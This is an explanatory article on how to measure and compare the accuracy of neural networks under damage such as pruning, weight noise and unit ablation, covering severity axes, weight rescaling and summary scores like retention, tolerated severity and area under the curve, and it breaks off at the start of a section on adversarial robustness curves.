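# Comparing how neural networks lose accuracy under damage

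## What a damage curve is and what must be fixed before two are compared

An artificial neural network consists of computing units that pass signals to one another through weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, such as sorting photographs into ten classes. An experimenter can then damage the network by deleting connections, switching off units or adding random noise to the weights, and test it again. Cognitive scientists do this to imitate brain injury, while engineers do it because chips fail and because a network that still works with most of its weights deleted takes less memory to store.

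A damage curve plots a network's accuracy on the same test against the amount of damage. Two curves can be drawn on one plot to compare how well two networks hold up. The result depends on what the experimenter damaged, how they measured the amount of damage on the horizontal axis and, for one common form of damage, on a rescaling of the weights that doesn't change what the network computes.

### The definition

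Start with a trained network, a damage operation and a severity s, the amount of damage. Most operations involve chance, so a single severity covers a great many different damaged networks. One random choice of what to break is a damage draw. The damage curve is the average over draws:

A(s) = mean test accuracy, over damage draws, of the network damaged at severity s

A(0) is the baseline accuracy. In practice, the mean comes from a limited number of draws. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) trained 20 networks on each of two sets of patterns and damaged every network 10 times at each level, so each point on their curves averages 200 tests. An average of 55% might mean that every draw left accuracy near 55%, or that half the draws did no harm and the other half left the network guessing.

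### Five forms of internal damage

Guest and colleagues surveyed models of brain injury and listed five ways of damaging them, each with a single number that sets the severity:

- Severing connections: w′ = m·w, where m is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise, drawn separately for each weight w. The severity is q.
- Weight noise: w′ = w + ε, with a separate random ε for every weight, usually Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The severity is σ.
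- Unit ablation: one draw of m per unit, which multiplies all of that unit's outgoing weights. This amounts to severing everything that leaves the unit.
- Activation noise: a′ = a + ε, where a is the output of a unit. The weights stay as they were.
- Weight scaling: w′ = c·w for every weight, with the same c between 0 and 1. The severity is 1 − c.

Weight scaling is deterministic, so each network needs only one test at each severity. If severing leaves each connection intact with probability 1 − q, the expected sum of the weighted signals reaching a unit is multiplied by 1 − q. Scaling with c = 1 − q therefore reproduces the average effect of severing without its random variation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the five forms of damage do the same kind of harm to behaviour.

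Alongside the form, a study needs to state the shape of the noise and whether biases were damaged. Guest and colleagues drew the noise in one of their models from a uniform distribution, and a uniform range of ±1.00 has a standard deviation of only about 0.58. Biases are the extra weights that set each unit's firing threshold. Modellers normally leave them undamaged, so an experiment that damages them too is a different test, even if it has the same name.

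Adding noise to the inputs is a different experiment again, because it corrupts the photograph and leaves the network intact. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, complain that people confuse input noise with damage to the network, and they reserve the word "robust" for systems that cope with bad inputs. The two also differ mathematically, because the response to input noise depends only on the function that the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same input-noise curve, but they can have different weight-damage curves, as the rescaling example below shows.

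### Random, targeted and worst-case damage

A damage curve depends on which connections are severed as well as how many. For random damage, the curve shows the mean accuracy over all possible choices of the given size. For worst-case damage, it shows the minimum, so it can never lie above the random curve. Targeted damage follows a rule, such as cutting one particular pathway to learn what it contributes, or removing the smallest weights first (magnitude pruning), as many compression methods do. Magnitude pruning usually does less harm than random removal because it is designed to find weights that matter little, so one network's curve under magnitude pruning cannot be fairly compared with another's under random severing.

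Exact worst-case curves can be computed only for tiny networks, because there are too many combinations of damage to test. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to remove 10 connections out of 100. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, sampled random faults for this sort of reason, and cite earlier work for the claim that sampling gives estimates very close to exhaustive testing. That claim is reasonable for average accuracy but not for the minimum, because a sample can estimate the mean well and still miss a rare disastrous combination.

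The way a part fails matters too. *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs* (Clay and Sequin, 1991) found that a failed hidden unit can cause much larger errors than the loss of its contribution, which is all that setting its output to zero simulates. Tolerance of one kind of fault also need not carry over to another. *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, 1989) found that greater generalisation made a CMAC network less sensitive to zeroed weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their extreme value. The ranking of two such networks may well reverse when the fault changes from one to the other.

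### Damage with and without retraining

Some experimenters retrain the damaged network before testing it, which is common practice in compression. The curve then measures recovery as well as tolerance of damage. It depends on the length of the retraining, the data and the settings, and a network that loses most of its accuracy when damaged may regain almost all of it after a few passes through the data. Two curves measured after retraining are comparable only if both networks had the same amount of retraining. If only one network was retrained, the difference between the curves reflects the procedures more than the networks.

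Duddu and colleagues distinguish active fault tolerance, where the system adapts or relearns after a fault appears, from passive fault tolerance, where designers build in redundancy beforehand. Damaging a network without retraining it tests only passive fault tolerance.

Differences in when damage occurs also make comparison harder. Faults can occur during training or after it, and Kulakov and colleagues treat tolerance to each as a separate property. For faults during training, they counted the learning steps the network needed, so their plot does not have accuracy on its vertical axis and is not a damage curve as defined here. Pruning during training is different from both kinds of fault because it is part of how the network is formed. Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, pruned networks during training and then zeroed individual weights to see whether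 the pruned networks had become more fragile. Kulakov and colleagues report that pruning did not significantly reduce tolerance, though this did not hold in every case.

### Baseline, ceiling and floor

Suppose damage reduces one network's accuracy from 95% to 80% and another's from 90% to 78%. The first is still more accurate, but it has lost more. Which network tolerated the damage better depends on the summary score, and no score is enough to decide unless the experimenter reports both baselines.

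The other end of the curve is the floor. With ten equally common classes, guessing yields 10%. With unequal classes, a broken network that gives the same answer to every input scores that class's share of the test set. The floor can also lie below guessing. In their object-naming test, Guest and colleagues took the most active name unit as the network's answer if its activation passed 0.5. Otherwise they recorded no response, so a network so damaged that no name unit ever passes 0.5 scores zero.

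Different networks look alike when their accuracy is near ceiling or floor. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer ranks first, so a network can lose most of its margin before its answer to any test item changes. Once both networks are guessing, further damage cannot separate them. The range of damage over which accuracy reveals differences can be narrow. When Guest and colleagues scaled the weights of a model of semantic memory, all the visible change occurred between c = 0.75 and c = 0.55, with the networks at ceiling or floor outside that range. Two networks that differed by 10 points only within that range would differ by an average of just 2 points over the whole range from 0 to 1. Testing only at c = 0.9 and c = 0.4 would show no difference between them.

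### The horizontal axis is a choice

Pruning papers report the amount of pruning as either sparsity or a compression ratio. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero. The compression ratio is the original number of weights divided by the number remaining, or 1/(1 − sparsity), so a sparsity of 50% is a ratio of 2. Going from 90% to 99% looks like a small step on a sparsity axis, but it raises the compression ratio from 10 to 100.

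This matters for slopes and averages. Suppose two networks, X and Y, have equal accuracy except that X is 5 points ahead between 50% and 75% sparsity and Y is 5 points ahead between 90% and 95%.

| Axis | Width of the stretch where X leads | Width of the stretch where Y leads |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, in percentage points | 25 | 5 |
| Compression ratio | 2 (from 2 to 4) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Doublings of the ratio | 1 | 1 |

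The choice of severity axis can change which of the same two networks comes out ahead. X wins by five to one when accuracy is averaged over sparsity, but Y wins by the same margin when it is averaged over compression ratio, and they tie on a logarithmic axis. Relabelling the axis preserves the ranking at any single severity, but not the curves' widths, areas or slopes, or the impression that one declines gently while the other drops sharply.

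Percentages also don't show the size of the network. At 90% sparsity, a network that began with ten million weights keeps a million, and one that began with a million keeps a hundred thousand. Comparing networks at equal percentages shows which has a smaller share of redundant weights, but choosing one for a small device requires comparing them at equal numbers of surviving weights.

Two forms of damage have no common axis unless somebody constructs one. Kulakov and colleagues plotted faulty units and faulty connections together, both in percent. Faulty units slowed learning more at low levels, but faulty connections slowed it more above 0.4%. They say that at 0.4%, both kinds of fault disable the same number of connections. So the order of the two curves depended a good deal on the total from which each percentage was calculated.

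### Why the size of the weights matters

The axis for weight noise has a deeper problem. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by exactly 10. As a result, multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and the next layer's incoming weights by 0.1 leaves the network's output unchanged.

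The smallest possible case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(w₁x + b₁), y = w₂h

1. Let x = 1, w₁ = 2, b₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. Then h = 3 and y = 9.
2. Rescale: w₁ = 20, b₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.3. Now h = 30, and y is still 9. The same holds for every other x, so the two networks compute the same function.
3. Add 0.1 to the first weight. The original output moves from 9 to 9.3, the rescaled one from 9 to 9.03.
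4. Undo that and add 0.1 to the second weight. The original output again moves to 9.3. The rescaled output jumps to 12.

If both weights receive independent noise of standard deviation σ, the output of the original network has a standard deviation of about 4.2σ and that of the rescaled network about 30σ. The rescaled network would look about seven times as fragile, even though the two networks behave identically on every input when undamaged. Rescaling can also make a network look more robust. Multiplying the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by 10 does not change its accuracy, since the highest score stays the highest, but noise of a fixed size on those weights then has a tenth of the effect.

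Severing is unaffected by this rescaling, because zero times 10 is still zero. Unit ablation and weight scaling are also unaffected. The rescaling does affect activation noise, and it affects pruning by size if all the network's weights are ranked in one list, because the layer that shrank by a factor of 10 then loses its weights first.

Trained networks do differ this much. Duddu and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and measured weight standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.452. Noise with σ = 0.05 is about as large as a typical weight in the regularised network, but only about a ninth as large as one in the other. Duddu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test by setting weights to zero instead of adding noise. Layers within one network also differ. Guest and colleagues added the same noise throughout one of their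 models, although the largest weights from the input side to the hidden units were a little above 1 and the largest among the hidden units were near 2.8.

The usual remedy is to set σ for each layer to κ times the standard deviation of that layer's weights, and to use κ as the severity. When a layer's weights grow by a factor of 10, so does its noise, which removes the difference in the example above.

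Scaling the noise to the spread of a layer's weights only partly solves the problem. The same rescaling can be applied to a single hidden unit, by scaling its incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down, and the spread of the whole layer only partly reflects that change. A few very large weights can also inflate the spread, which increases the noise on all the small ones. In a pruned network, the spread depends on whether the zeros are counted. If 90% of the weights are zero and the rest are centred on zero, including the zeros cuts the measured spread to about a third. Relative noise is also sometimes the wrong measure. If a device disturbs every stored weight by a known absolute amount, large weights do protect the network on that device, and dividing by the spread removes the effect its designer wants to measure. Reporting results for both absolute and relative noise takes little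 extra work.

### Graceful degradation and fault tolerance

Comparisons of damaged neural networks still use two terms from engineers who studied damaged machines well before neural networks became popular. One is "fault tolerance", which the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis recalls introducing in a conference paper of November 1967, after he had designed a spacecraft computer to survive twelve unattended years on the way to Neptune. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, later defined it as preserving correct service while faults are active. The term is pass-or-fail and needs a stated class of tolerable faults, without which Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, considered it meaningless.

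Graceful degradation describes how a system behaves once its service gets worse. By 1975, Borgerson and Freitas were modelling computers that carry on with whatever units still work, in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*. Neural network researchers took up the phrase. Coyne (2023), in *Imperfect patterns*, quotes Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, early champions of such networks, as writing that retrieval in their model degrades gracefully "both under degraded input and under damage". This description combines the two experiments that Kulakov and colleagues wanted to separate.

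Fault tolerance and graceful degradation are different features of a damage curve. Fault tolerance is a stretch at the left where accuracy stays at the required level. Graceful degradation is the absence of a sudden fall anywhere on the curve. A network that keeps its baseline accuracy until 30% of its connections are gone and then drops to chance is fault tolerant, but it does not degrade gracefully. Another network might lose a little accuracy with every connection removed, which is graceful degradation without fault tolerance. The curves of two such networks will probably cross, and an engineer who needs guaranteed performance at 20% damage will pick the first network.

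Duddu and colleagues define complete fault tolerance and graceful degradation on one scale. A network is ε-fault tolerant if faults change its output by no more than ε. Complete fault tolerance means ε = 0, and they treat ε above zero as graceful degradation. But a bound at one fault level doesn't limit the change at the next, so a network can satisfy the definition and still collapse under slightly more damage. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025) instead requires performance to decrease gradually, "without abrupt collapse", but gives no numerical threshold for "abrupt".

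Whether a network's decline looks graceful can depend on the range of damage examined. Kulakov and colleagues disabled units in a network of 2,000 that had learned 20 pairs of patterns, and ran each simulation 1,000 times. The probability of a correct output was 90% with 2% of the units disabled, 60% with 5% and 50% with 10%. They describe this decline as "in some sense graceful". But the probability fell 30 percentage points between 2% and 5% damage and only 10 between 5% and 10%, so a reader who saw only the first interval could fairly call it a collapse.

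## Scores that summarise a damage curve

Two people can look at the same damage curve and disagree about whether it shows a graceful decline or a collapse. A summary score replaces that judgement with a number, but it discards most of the information in the curve, and different scores can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

Two invented networks, A and B, will serve as the example throughout. Both sort images into ten equally common classes, so chance level is 0.10. An experimenter severs the same percentages of connections in each and records the average accuracy:

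| Connections severed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Network B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Network A loses almost no accuracy at 20% damage, but its accuracy drops steeply after that. Network B loses accuracy from the start, but it still classifies 45% of the images correctly at the damage level where A has fallen to chance. The calculations below join the tested points with straight lines, so the two curves cross near 28% damage.

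### What "degrades faster" can mean

Suppose that the same damage takes a strong network from 0.95 to 0.85 and a weak one from 0.60 to 0.52. There are at least three ways to say how much each has lost:

| Measure of loss | Strong network | Weak network | Which lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 8 | Strong |
| Share of baseline accuracy | 10.5% | 13.3% | Weak |
| Growth in error | 0.05 to 0.15, a tripling | 0.40 to 0.48, up by a fifth | Strong |

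All three rows come from the same four accuracies, so further testing could not settle which network "degrades faster". The choice of score depends on its purpose. Per thousand images, damage adds 100 mistakes for the strong network and 80 for the weak one, and this count suits someone who pays for each mistake. The relative increase suits a team that corrects every mistake by hand, because damage to the strong network triples the team's workload, while damage to the weak one adds a fifth. The share of baseline suits a researcher who wants to know what fraction of a network's original ability survives.

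When the baselines are equal, all three measures depend only on accuracy after damage, so they rank the networks identically. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tested networks on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes. Networks that read handwritten digits started at about the same accuracy as networks that read digits blended with photographs, so the raw curves alone showed that the blended-image networks lost accuracy faster. Most of their comparisons were harder because the baselines differed. One architecture reached about 99% on digits but only about 80% on photographs of objects, so which network lost more accuracy depends on the convention used to measure the drop.

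### Scores at a single severity

The simplest scores use the curve at one severity s, usually together with the baseline. With c for chance level, they are:

- Accuracy: A(s)
- Absolute drop: A(0) − A(s)
- Retention: A(s) / A(0)
- Chance-corrected retention: (A(s) − c) / (A(0) − c)
- Error ratio: (1 − A(s)) / (1 − A(0))

Here are their values for the two example networks at 20% and 30% damage:

| Score | A at 20% | B at 20% | A at 30% | B at 30% |
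|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Absolute drop | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Retention | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Chance-corrected retention | 0.941 | 0.875 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Error ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

Accuracy at one severity is the right score for a device with a known fault rate, because it is the accuracy the user will get. However, it doesn't distinguish a network that withstood the damage from one that started with higher accuracy. The other scores correct for starting accuracy in different ways, so they can disagree. For example, at 20% damage network A has lost half as many points as network B, but both have doubled their error.

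The corrections also change where the curves cross. The retention curves of A and B cross near 25% damage, where A's raw accuracy is still higher. At 26% damage, A is more accurate (0.78 against 0.75) although it has kept a smaller share of its baseline accuracy (82% against 84%). A is therefore the better choice for use at that severity, regardless of its retention.

Kunhardt and colleagues argue for dividing by the baseline. Their score for two attack strengths is the relative change in accuracy, (A(s) − A(0)) / A(0), which is retention minus one. They consider it less biased than the plain difference because they care about the loss relative to a network's starting accuracy. This preference is reasonable but not neutral, because division treats two networks as equally tolerant if damage destroys the same fraction of their correct answers, while subtraction does so if they lose the same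 number of percentage points. Damage to real networks may not follow either rule.

Dividing by the baseline also leaves chance accuracy in the score, so a network reduced to guessing still scores c/A(0), which is 0.105 for A and 0.111 for B. This hardly matters with ten classes but matters a great deal with two, and Kunhardt and colleagues warn that their normalisation misleads when chance levels differ. For example, if a two-class network falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and a ten-class network falls from 0.90 to 0.65, the two-class network has the higher retention, 0.78 against 0.72. After correction for chance, the ten-class network does better, keeping 69% of its advantage over guessing while the two-class network keeps 50%.

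Chance-corrected retention assumes that a network classifies a fraction k of the images reliably and guesses the rest. Its accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is chance accuracy, so k = (A − c)/(1 − c). Dividing k after damage by k before damage gives the retention. Real networks don't divide images so neatly. For unequal chance levels, Kunhardt and colleagues suggest d′, a measure from the psychology of perception of how well an observer separates the alternatives, in units of the noise. Both corrections become unstable when the baseline is close to chance. If a network starts at 0.12 on a ten-class test, a change of one percentage point in its accuracy after damage moves its chance-corrected retention by 50 percentage points.

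Choosing suitable test items can also equalise the starting point. In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler tested three well-known image classifiers on 590 photographs degraded in 14 ways. He chose photographs that one of them, ResNet50, classified correctly before degradation. That guarantees perfect initial accuracy for ResNet50 but not for the other two, so a fair comparison would use photographs that all three classified correctly.

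The score is the fraction of originally correct items that stay correct after damage. Retention can never be lower than this score, because it also counts items that the network got wrong before damage and gets right afterwards. If damage reduces a ten-class network with a baseline accuracy of 0.60 to guessing, the score is 0.10 and retention is 0.17.

### Tolerated severity

The scores so far fix the damage and read off the accuracy. Tolerated severity fixes the accuracy and reads off the damage:

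T(x) = the largest s for which A(s) ≥ x · A(0)

In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) studied networks whose weights are stored in memory that occasionally flips a bit. Their score, R(0.95), is the highest bit-error rate at which average accuracy is still at least 95% of baseline. One of their networks read handwritten digits with a baseline accuracy of 0.9961, so its threshold was 0.9463. They corrupted 40 copies of the network at each error rate and found an average accuracy of 0.94875 at a rate of 0.012 and 0.9339 at 0.013. R(0.95) is therefore 0.012, the highest tested rate at which accuracy stayed above the threshold. Linear interpolation between the two points would give 0.0122.

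For network A, 95% of baseline is 0.9025, and the curve reaches that level at about 19% damage. For B the threshold is 0.855, which it reaches at about 11%. So A tolerates nearly twice as much damage, at that threshold. Other thresholds give a different picture:

| Share of baseline required | A tolerates | B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 11% |
| 90% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 50% |

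The order changes at a share of about 85%, where the two retention curves cross. Most published thresholds are near the top of that table, where networks that resist light damage do well. Swingler used a low threshold, recording how much degradation brought accuracy down to 50%.

A threshold relative to baseline also requires less accuracy from the weaker network. If an application needs 85% accuracy regardless of baseline, A tolerates 22.5% damage and B only 11.7%. If it needs 92%, B falls short even when undamaged.

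Unlike areas and slopes, tolerated severity ranks networks the same way whether the axis shows sparsity or compression ratio. It is also measured in units of damage, so an engineer can compare it directly with the error rate of a memory chip.

The tolerated severity depends only on where the curve crosses the accuracy threshold, which is a weakness. If the curve is nearly flat there, a tiny change in accuracy can shift the score a long way. Qin and colleagues also tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with bit errors in a single layer. Between error rates of 0.009 and 0.013, its average accuracy stayed between 0.8365 and 0.8373, just above the threshold of 0.8338. They report a tolerance of about 0.012. Applied strictly to their averages, the definition gives 0.013, but it would have given 0.008 if every average had been 0.4 percentage points lower. When a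 curve dips below the threshold and recovers, the "largest severity above the threshold" and the "first severity below it" differ, so authors need to specify which one they mean. Neither measures how the network fails afterwards, so a network that drops to chance just past the threshold can have the same tolerated severity as one that loses only another percentage point.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) call the same quantity "prune potential", which is the largest fraction of weights that one can remove while the network still matches its original performance. They retrained the networks after each round of pruning and found that prune potential varied considerably with the test, and that small changes in the input images could reduce it a lot. A network with most of its weights removed may match the original on ordinary test images but fall behind it on noisy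 ones. Tolerated severity therefore depends on the test set as well as the network, and a figure from clean images is a poor guide to how far one can safely prune a network that will be used in bad weather or with a dirty lens.

### Area under the curve and area between curves

The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range, is the average accuracy between two severities:

Mean accuracy from s₀ to s₁ = 1/(s₁ − s₀) × ∫ A(s) ds, integrated from s₀ to s₁

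With only a few tested severities, the usual estimate is the trapezoid rule. It averages the accuracies at each pair of neighbouring severities, multiplies each average by the distance between them, adds up the results and divides by the width of the whole range. For network A from 0% to 50% damage, the five pairs average 0.945, 0.92, 0.80, 0.525 and 0.225, which have a mean of 0.683. Network B scores higher over the whole range, at 0.731, but A scores higher over the first 20%, at 0.933 to B's 0.855.

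A plain mean of the tested points can differ from the curve's average over the whole range, especially when the points are unevenly spaced. Kunhardt and colleagues tested nine attack strengths from 0 to 0.3, and four of the nine were at 0.05 or below. A plain mean would give those four 44% of the weight, although they cover only a sixth of the range. They avoided this by using the trapezoid rule.

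For unequal baselines, they divide the average by the starting accuracy:

R = 1/(A(s₀)(s₁ − s₀)) × ∫ A(s) ds, integrated from s₀ to s₁

This R equals the average retention over the range, or one plus the average relative change, as Kunhardt and colleagues show in an appendix. It is a different quantity from Qin and colleagues' R(x). A value of 1 means that average accuracy over the range equalled the starting accuracy. Over the full range A scores 0.719 and B 0.812, so normalising widens B's lead. R has the same problems as retention, including its dependence on equal chance levels. Kunhardt and colleagues also assume that R cannot exceed 1, because they would not count a change that raised accuracy as an attack. But damage inside a network can raise accuracy, and R exceeds 1 whenever average accuracy over the range is above the baseline.

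The software package safeai can restore the advantage of a good baseline, which Kunhardt and colleagues remove. It scores how stable a network's predictions are as its inputs get noisier, comparing them with the network's own earlier predictions instead of the right answers. Because a network can be perfectly stable and mostly wrong, the package can multiply the whole curve by a separate score for baseline performance before calculating the area under it. Two published areas may therefore differ in whether they reward a good baseline, even if both have a name like "area under the robustness curve".

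The area between curves compares two networks directly:

Mean gap = 1/(s₁ − s₀) × ∫ [A₁(s) − A₂(s)] ds, integrated from s₀ to s₁

The average signed gap between curves A and B is the difference between their average accuracies, −0.048 for A minus B over the full range. A small gap can mean that the curves lie close together or that large differences in opposite directions cancel. Here much of it is due to cancellation, because the average gap is 0.127, more than twice as large, when every difference is counted as positive. Reporting both numbers, or reporting the gap separately on each side of the crossing, shows that the curves cross.

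Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, use the area between a network's curve and that of a naive classifier, which on ten equal classes is a flat line at 10%. They call it the Accuracy-Robustness Area and integrate until the network is no better than the naive one, so nobody has to choose an upper limit. For a curve that falls in a roughly straight line, the area is close to a triangle's:

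Area ≈ ½ × S × (A(0) − c)

where S is the attack strength at which the network reaches the naive level. One of the networks they compared had a baseline of 90.9% and reached that level at a strength of about 0.03, for an area of 0.0124. Their own had a baseline of only 68.4% but lasted until about 0.07, for an area of 0.0197. On this score it wins by a factor of 1.6, even though it is the less accurate network up to a strength of about 0.013, at which, according to Woods and colleagues, people would generally see no change in the image. Whether the extra robustness is worth 22 points on undisturbed images depends on how often strong attacks occur, and the area contains no information about that.

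Integrating until the network fails also has a practical drawback, because it requires testing up to that level of damage. Network A's area above chance is complete at 50% damage, but Network B is still well above chance there, so the existing data give only a lower bound on its area.

### Local slope

To find where accuracy falls fastest, divide the loss between two nearby severities by the distance between them:

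Slope at s ≈ (A(s) − A(s + h)) / h

Between 0% and 10% damage, A loses 0.1 points of accuracy for each percentage point of damage and B loses 0.4. Between 30% and 40%, A loses 3.5 and B loses 1.2. "Degrades faster" is therefore still ambiguous even when loss is measured in points, because B degrades faster in the first range and A in the second.

Swingler judges a network to be more fragile when its damage curve is steeper. This works when the curves start together and keep their order, but it fails near the floor. If damage continued beyond 50%, network A's slope would be about zero because its accuracy could hardly fall further, while B's would still be steep. Averaging the slope over a whole range doesn't solve this, because the average is just the absolute drop divided by the width of the range and ignores the curve's shape between the endpoints.

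Slopes also magnify sampling error. If the accuracy at each severity has a standard error of one point, the slope between severities 10 percentage points apart has a standard error of 0.14 accuracy points per percentage point of damage. For severities 2 percentage points apart, it is 0.71. Testing severities closer together locates a steep fall more precisely but requires many more damage draws at each one.

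### Fitted curves

A fitted formula uses all the points and smooths out some of that error. The experimenter picks a family of curves, finds the curve in it closest to each network's data, and compares the networks by the parameters of their fitted curves.

For pruning with retraining, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, plotted error against density, the fraction of weights remaining, with both axes logarithmic. The curves had a common shape. Error stays near its original level while density is high, then rises along a straight line, then levels off again. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, so they chose a formula that joins two plateaus with a power law:

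E(d) = E₀ × [(d² + p²(E₁/E₀)^(2/γ)) / (d² + p²)]^(γ/2)

Here d is the density, E₀ the error of the unpruned network, E₁ the error on the high plateau, γ the steepness of the rise and p the density at which the rise reaches the high plateau. Error starts to rise at a density of p(E₁/E₀)^(1/γ), which is one definition of the drop-off point.

If E₀ = 0.05, E₁ = 0.80, γ = 1 and p = 0.005, the error starts to rise at a density of 0.005 × 16 = 0.08, or 92% sparsity. The formula gives an error of 0.07 there, 0.11 at a density of 0.04 and 0.20 at 0.02, so the error comes close to doubling each time the density halves. With a larger γ the error would rise more steeply, and with a smaller p, all else equal, it would start to rise at a higher sparsity.

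Rosenfeld and colleagues measured E₀ and fitted the other three parameters separately for each combination of network size and training-set size. Across more than 4,000 pruned networks, the estimated error differed from the actual error by less than 2% on average, with a standard deviation below 4%. For a true error of 10%, that means an estimate of about 9.8%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. This close fit with three free parameters supports using the formula for networks pruned and retrained in their way, but it is not evidence about random damage without retraining. The largest visible misfit was at high densities, where light pruning slightly reduced the error. The formula treats the plateau as flat, so it would miss this effect in a study of whether mild damage helps.

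Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use a different family for noise added to inputs. On the vertical axis they put an upper bound, one that the network's error stays under with 95% probability, divided by the baseline error. To this they fit a Gompertz function, an asymmetrical S-shaped curve that is common in models of growth:

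f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

In their formula, d and a are the lower and upper plateaus, b is the growth rate, and c is the inflection point, the noise level at which error grows fastest. These meanings of c and d differ from the earlier ones. Levene and Harris also mark the "knee", the point before the inflection where the curve bends most sharply, as the end of the initial stretch in which error grows slowly.

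They fitted networks trained on five data sets, and every fit had an R² above 0.99. To compare two curves they first remove the plateaus, rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1. Two rescaled curves with different growth rates then cross at

σ* = (b₁c₁ − b₂c₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

and the share of the noise range over which one lies below the other serves as an index of relative robustness.

The index is easy to compute, but its top ranking is doubtful. It ranks a network that predicts cancer death rates as the most robust of the five and one that diagnoses heart disease fourth. Yet the error bound for the cancer network reaches twice its baseline error at σ = 0.055, while the bound for the heart-disease network is still below twice its baseline at σ = 1, the strongest noise in the study. The rescaling discards the height of the curves, which accounts for most of the difference between these two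 networks. They are hard to compare in any case, because the cancer network predicts a quantity and its error has no upper limit, while the heart-disease network predicts a class and its score cannot exceed 1.

A Gompertz curve has covered only 37% of the distance between its plateaus at its inflection point. The cancer network's curve reaches that point at σ = 0.97, almost at the end of the tested range, so its upper plateau of 242 times the baseline error is a guess about untested noise levels. The rescaling divides by that plateau value. The knee is also an unreliable drop-off point, because the cancer network's bound is already 17.6 times the baseline error at its knee (σ = 0.41), and because the sharpest bend moves when either axis is stretched. Even a curve with a high R², which passes close to the measured points, can have unreliable parameter values.

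### Matching the score to the purpose

An engineer who knows a device's fault rate needs only the accuracy at that severity. One who knows the required accuracy but not the fault rate should use tolerated severity with an absolute threshold, measured on test data similar to what the network will process in use. The same advice applies to compression, with severity counted in surviving weights. Researchers asking whether one training method makes networks more tolerant than another should first try to match the baselines. If they can't, retention with a correction for chance is a sensible default, provided the paper also reports both baselines and the raw accuracies. Slopes and fitted parameters suit questions about where a collapse begins, and they require closely spaced severities around that point.

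Averaging accuracy across severities is appropriate when the severity is uncertain. The area under the curve is the expected accuracy of a network whose damage is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Real devices seldom follow that distribution, but experimenters can weight each severity by its likelihood instead. If 80% of devices suffer between 0% and 20% damage and the other 20% suffer between 20% and 50%, spread evenly within each band, network A averages 0.849 and network B averages 0.814. B has the higher average when every severity up to 50% counts equally.

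Choosing the range is a crude way of choosing those weights, because everything outside it gets a weight of zero. For the two example networks, the upper limit alone decides the winner:

| Range of damage | Mean accuracy, A | Mean accuracy, B | Divided by baseline, A | Divided by baseline, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.933 | 0.855 | 0.982 | 0.950 |
| 0–30% | 0.888 | 0.823 | 0.935 | 0.915 |
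| 0–40% | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| 0–50% | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.719 | 0.812 |

Mean accuracy favours A for any upper limit below about 42% and B for any limit above it. Dividing by the baseline moves this crossover to about 35%. Anyone who has already seen the curves can therefore pick the winner by picking the limit, even without meaning to mislead, for instance by stopping the tests once the favoured network starts to fail.

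Kunhardt and colleagues chose an upper limit of 0.3 because many undefended classifiers fail at that strength, and used the same range for every network. Swingler tuned his step size by experiment so that accuracy would be close to zero after 30 steps. Basing the limit on where the tested networks fail is acceptable if they all share the same limit. If each network's limit were set where that network fails, a fragile network and a tough one could get the same average. A limit based on the application is better, such as the worst fault rate a manufacturer expects over a chip's lifetime. In either case, the experimenter should write down the range, the severity axis and any threshold before testing the networks being compared, and publish the accuracy at every tested severity so that readers can apply a different range.

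## Mathematical results on crossing curves

The range of severities chosen can change which of two networks has the higher average accuracy only if their accuracy curves cross. Most of the mathematics about crossings comes from research on adversarial images, where severity is the size of the change an attacker may make to the input. Some of it also applies to damage inside a network, but the rest depends on a property of attacks that random damage lacks.

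### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed describing a classifier by its error at every attack strength ε instead of at one:

R(ε) = share of inputs that some perturbation of size at most ε turns into an error

Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count as errors, so R(0) is its ordinary error rate. R is an error curve, so lower is better.

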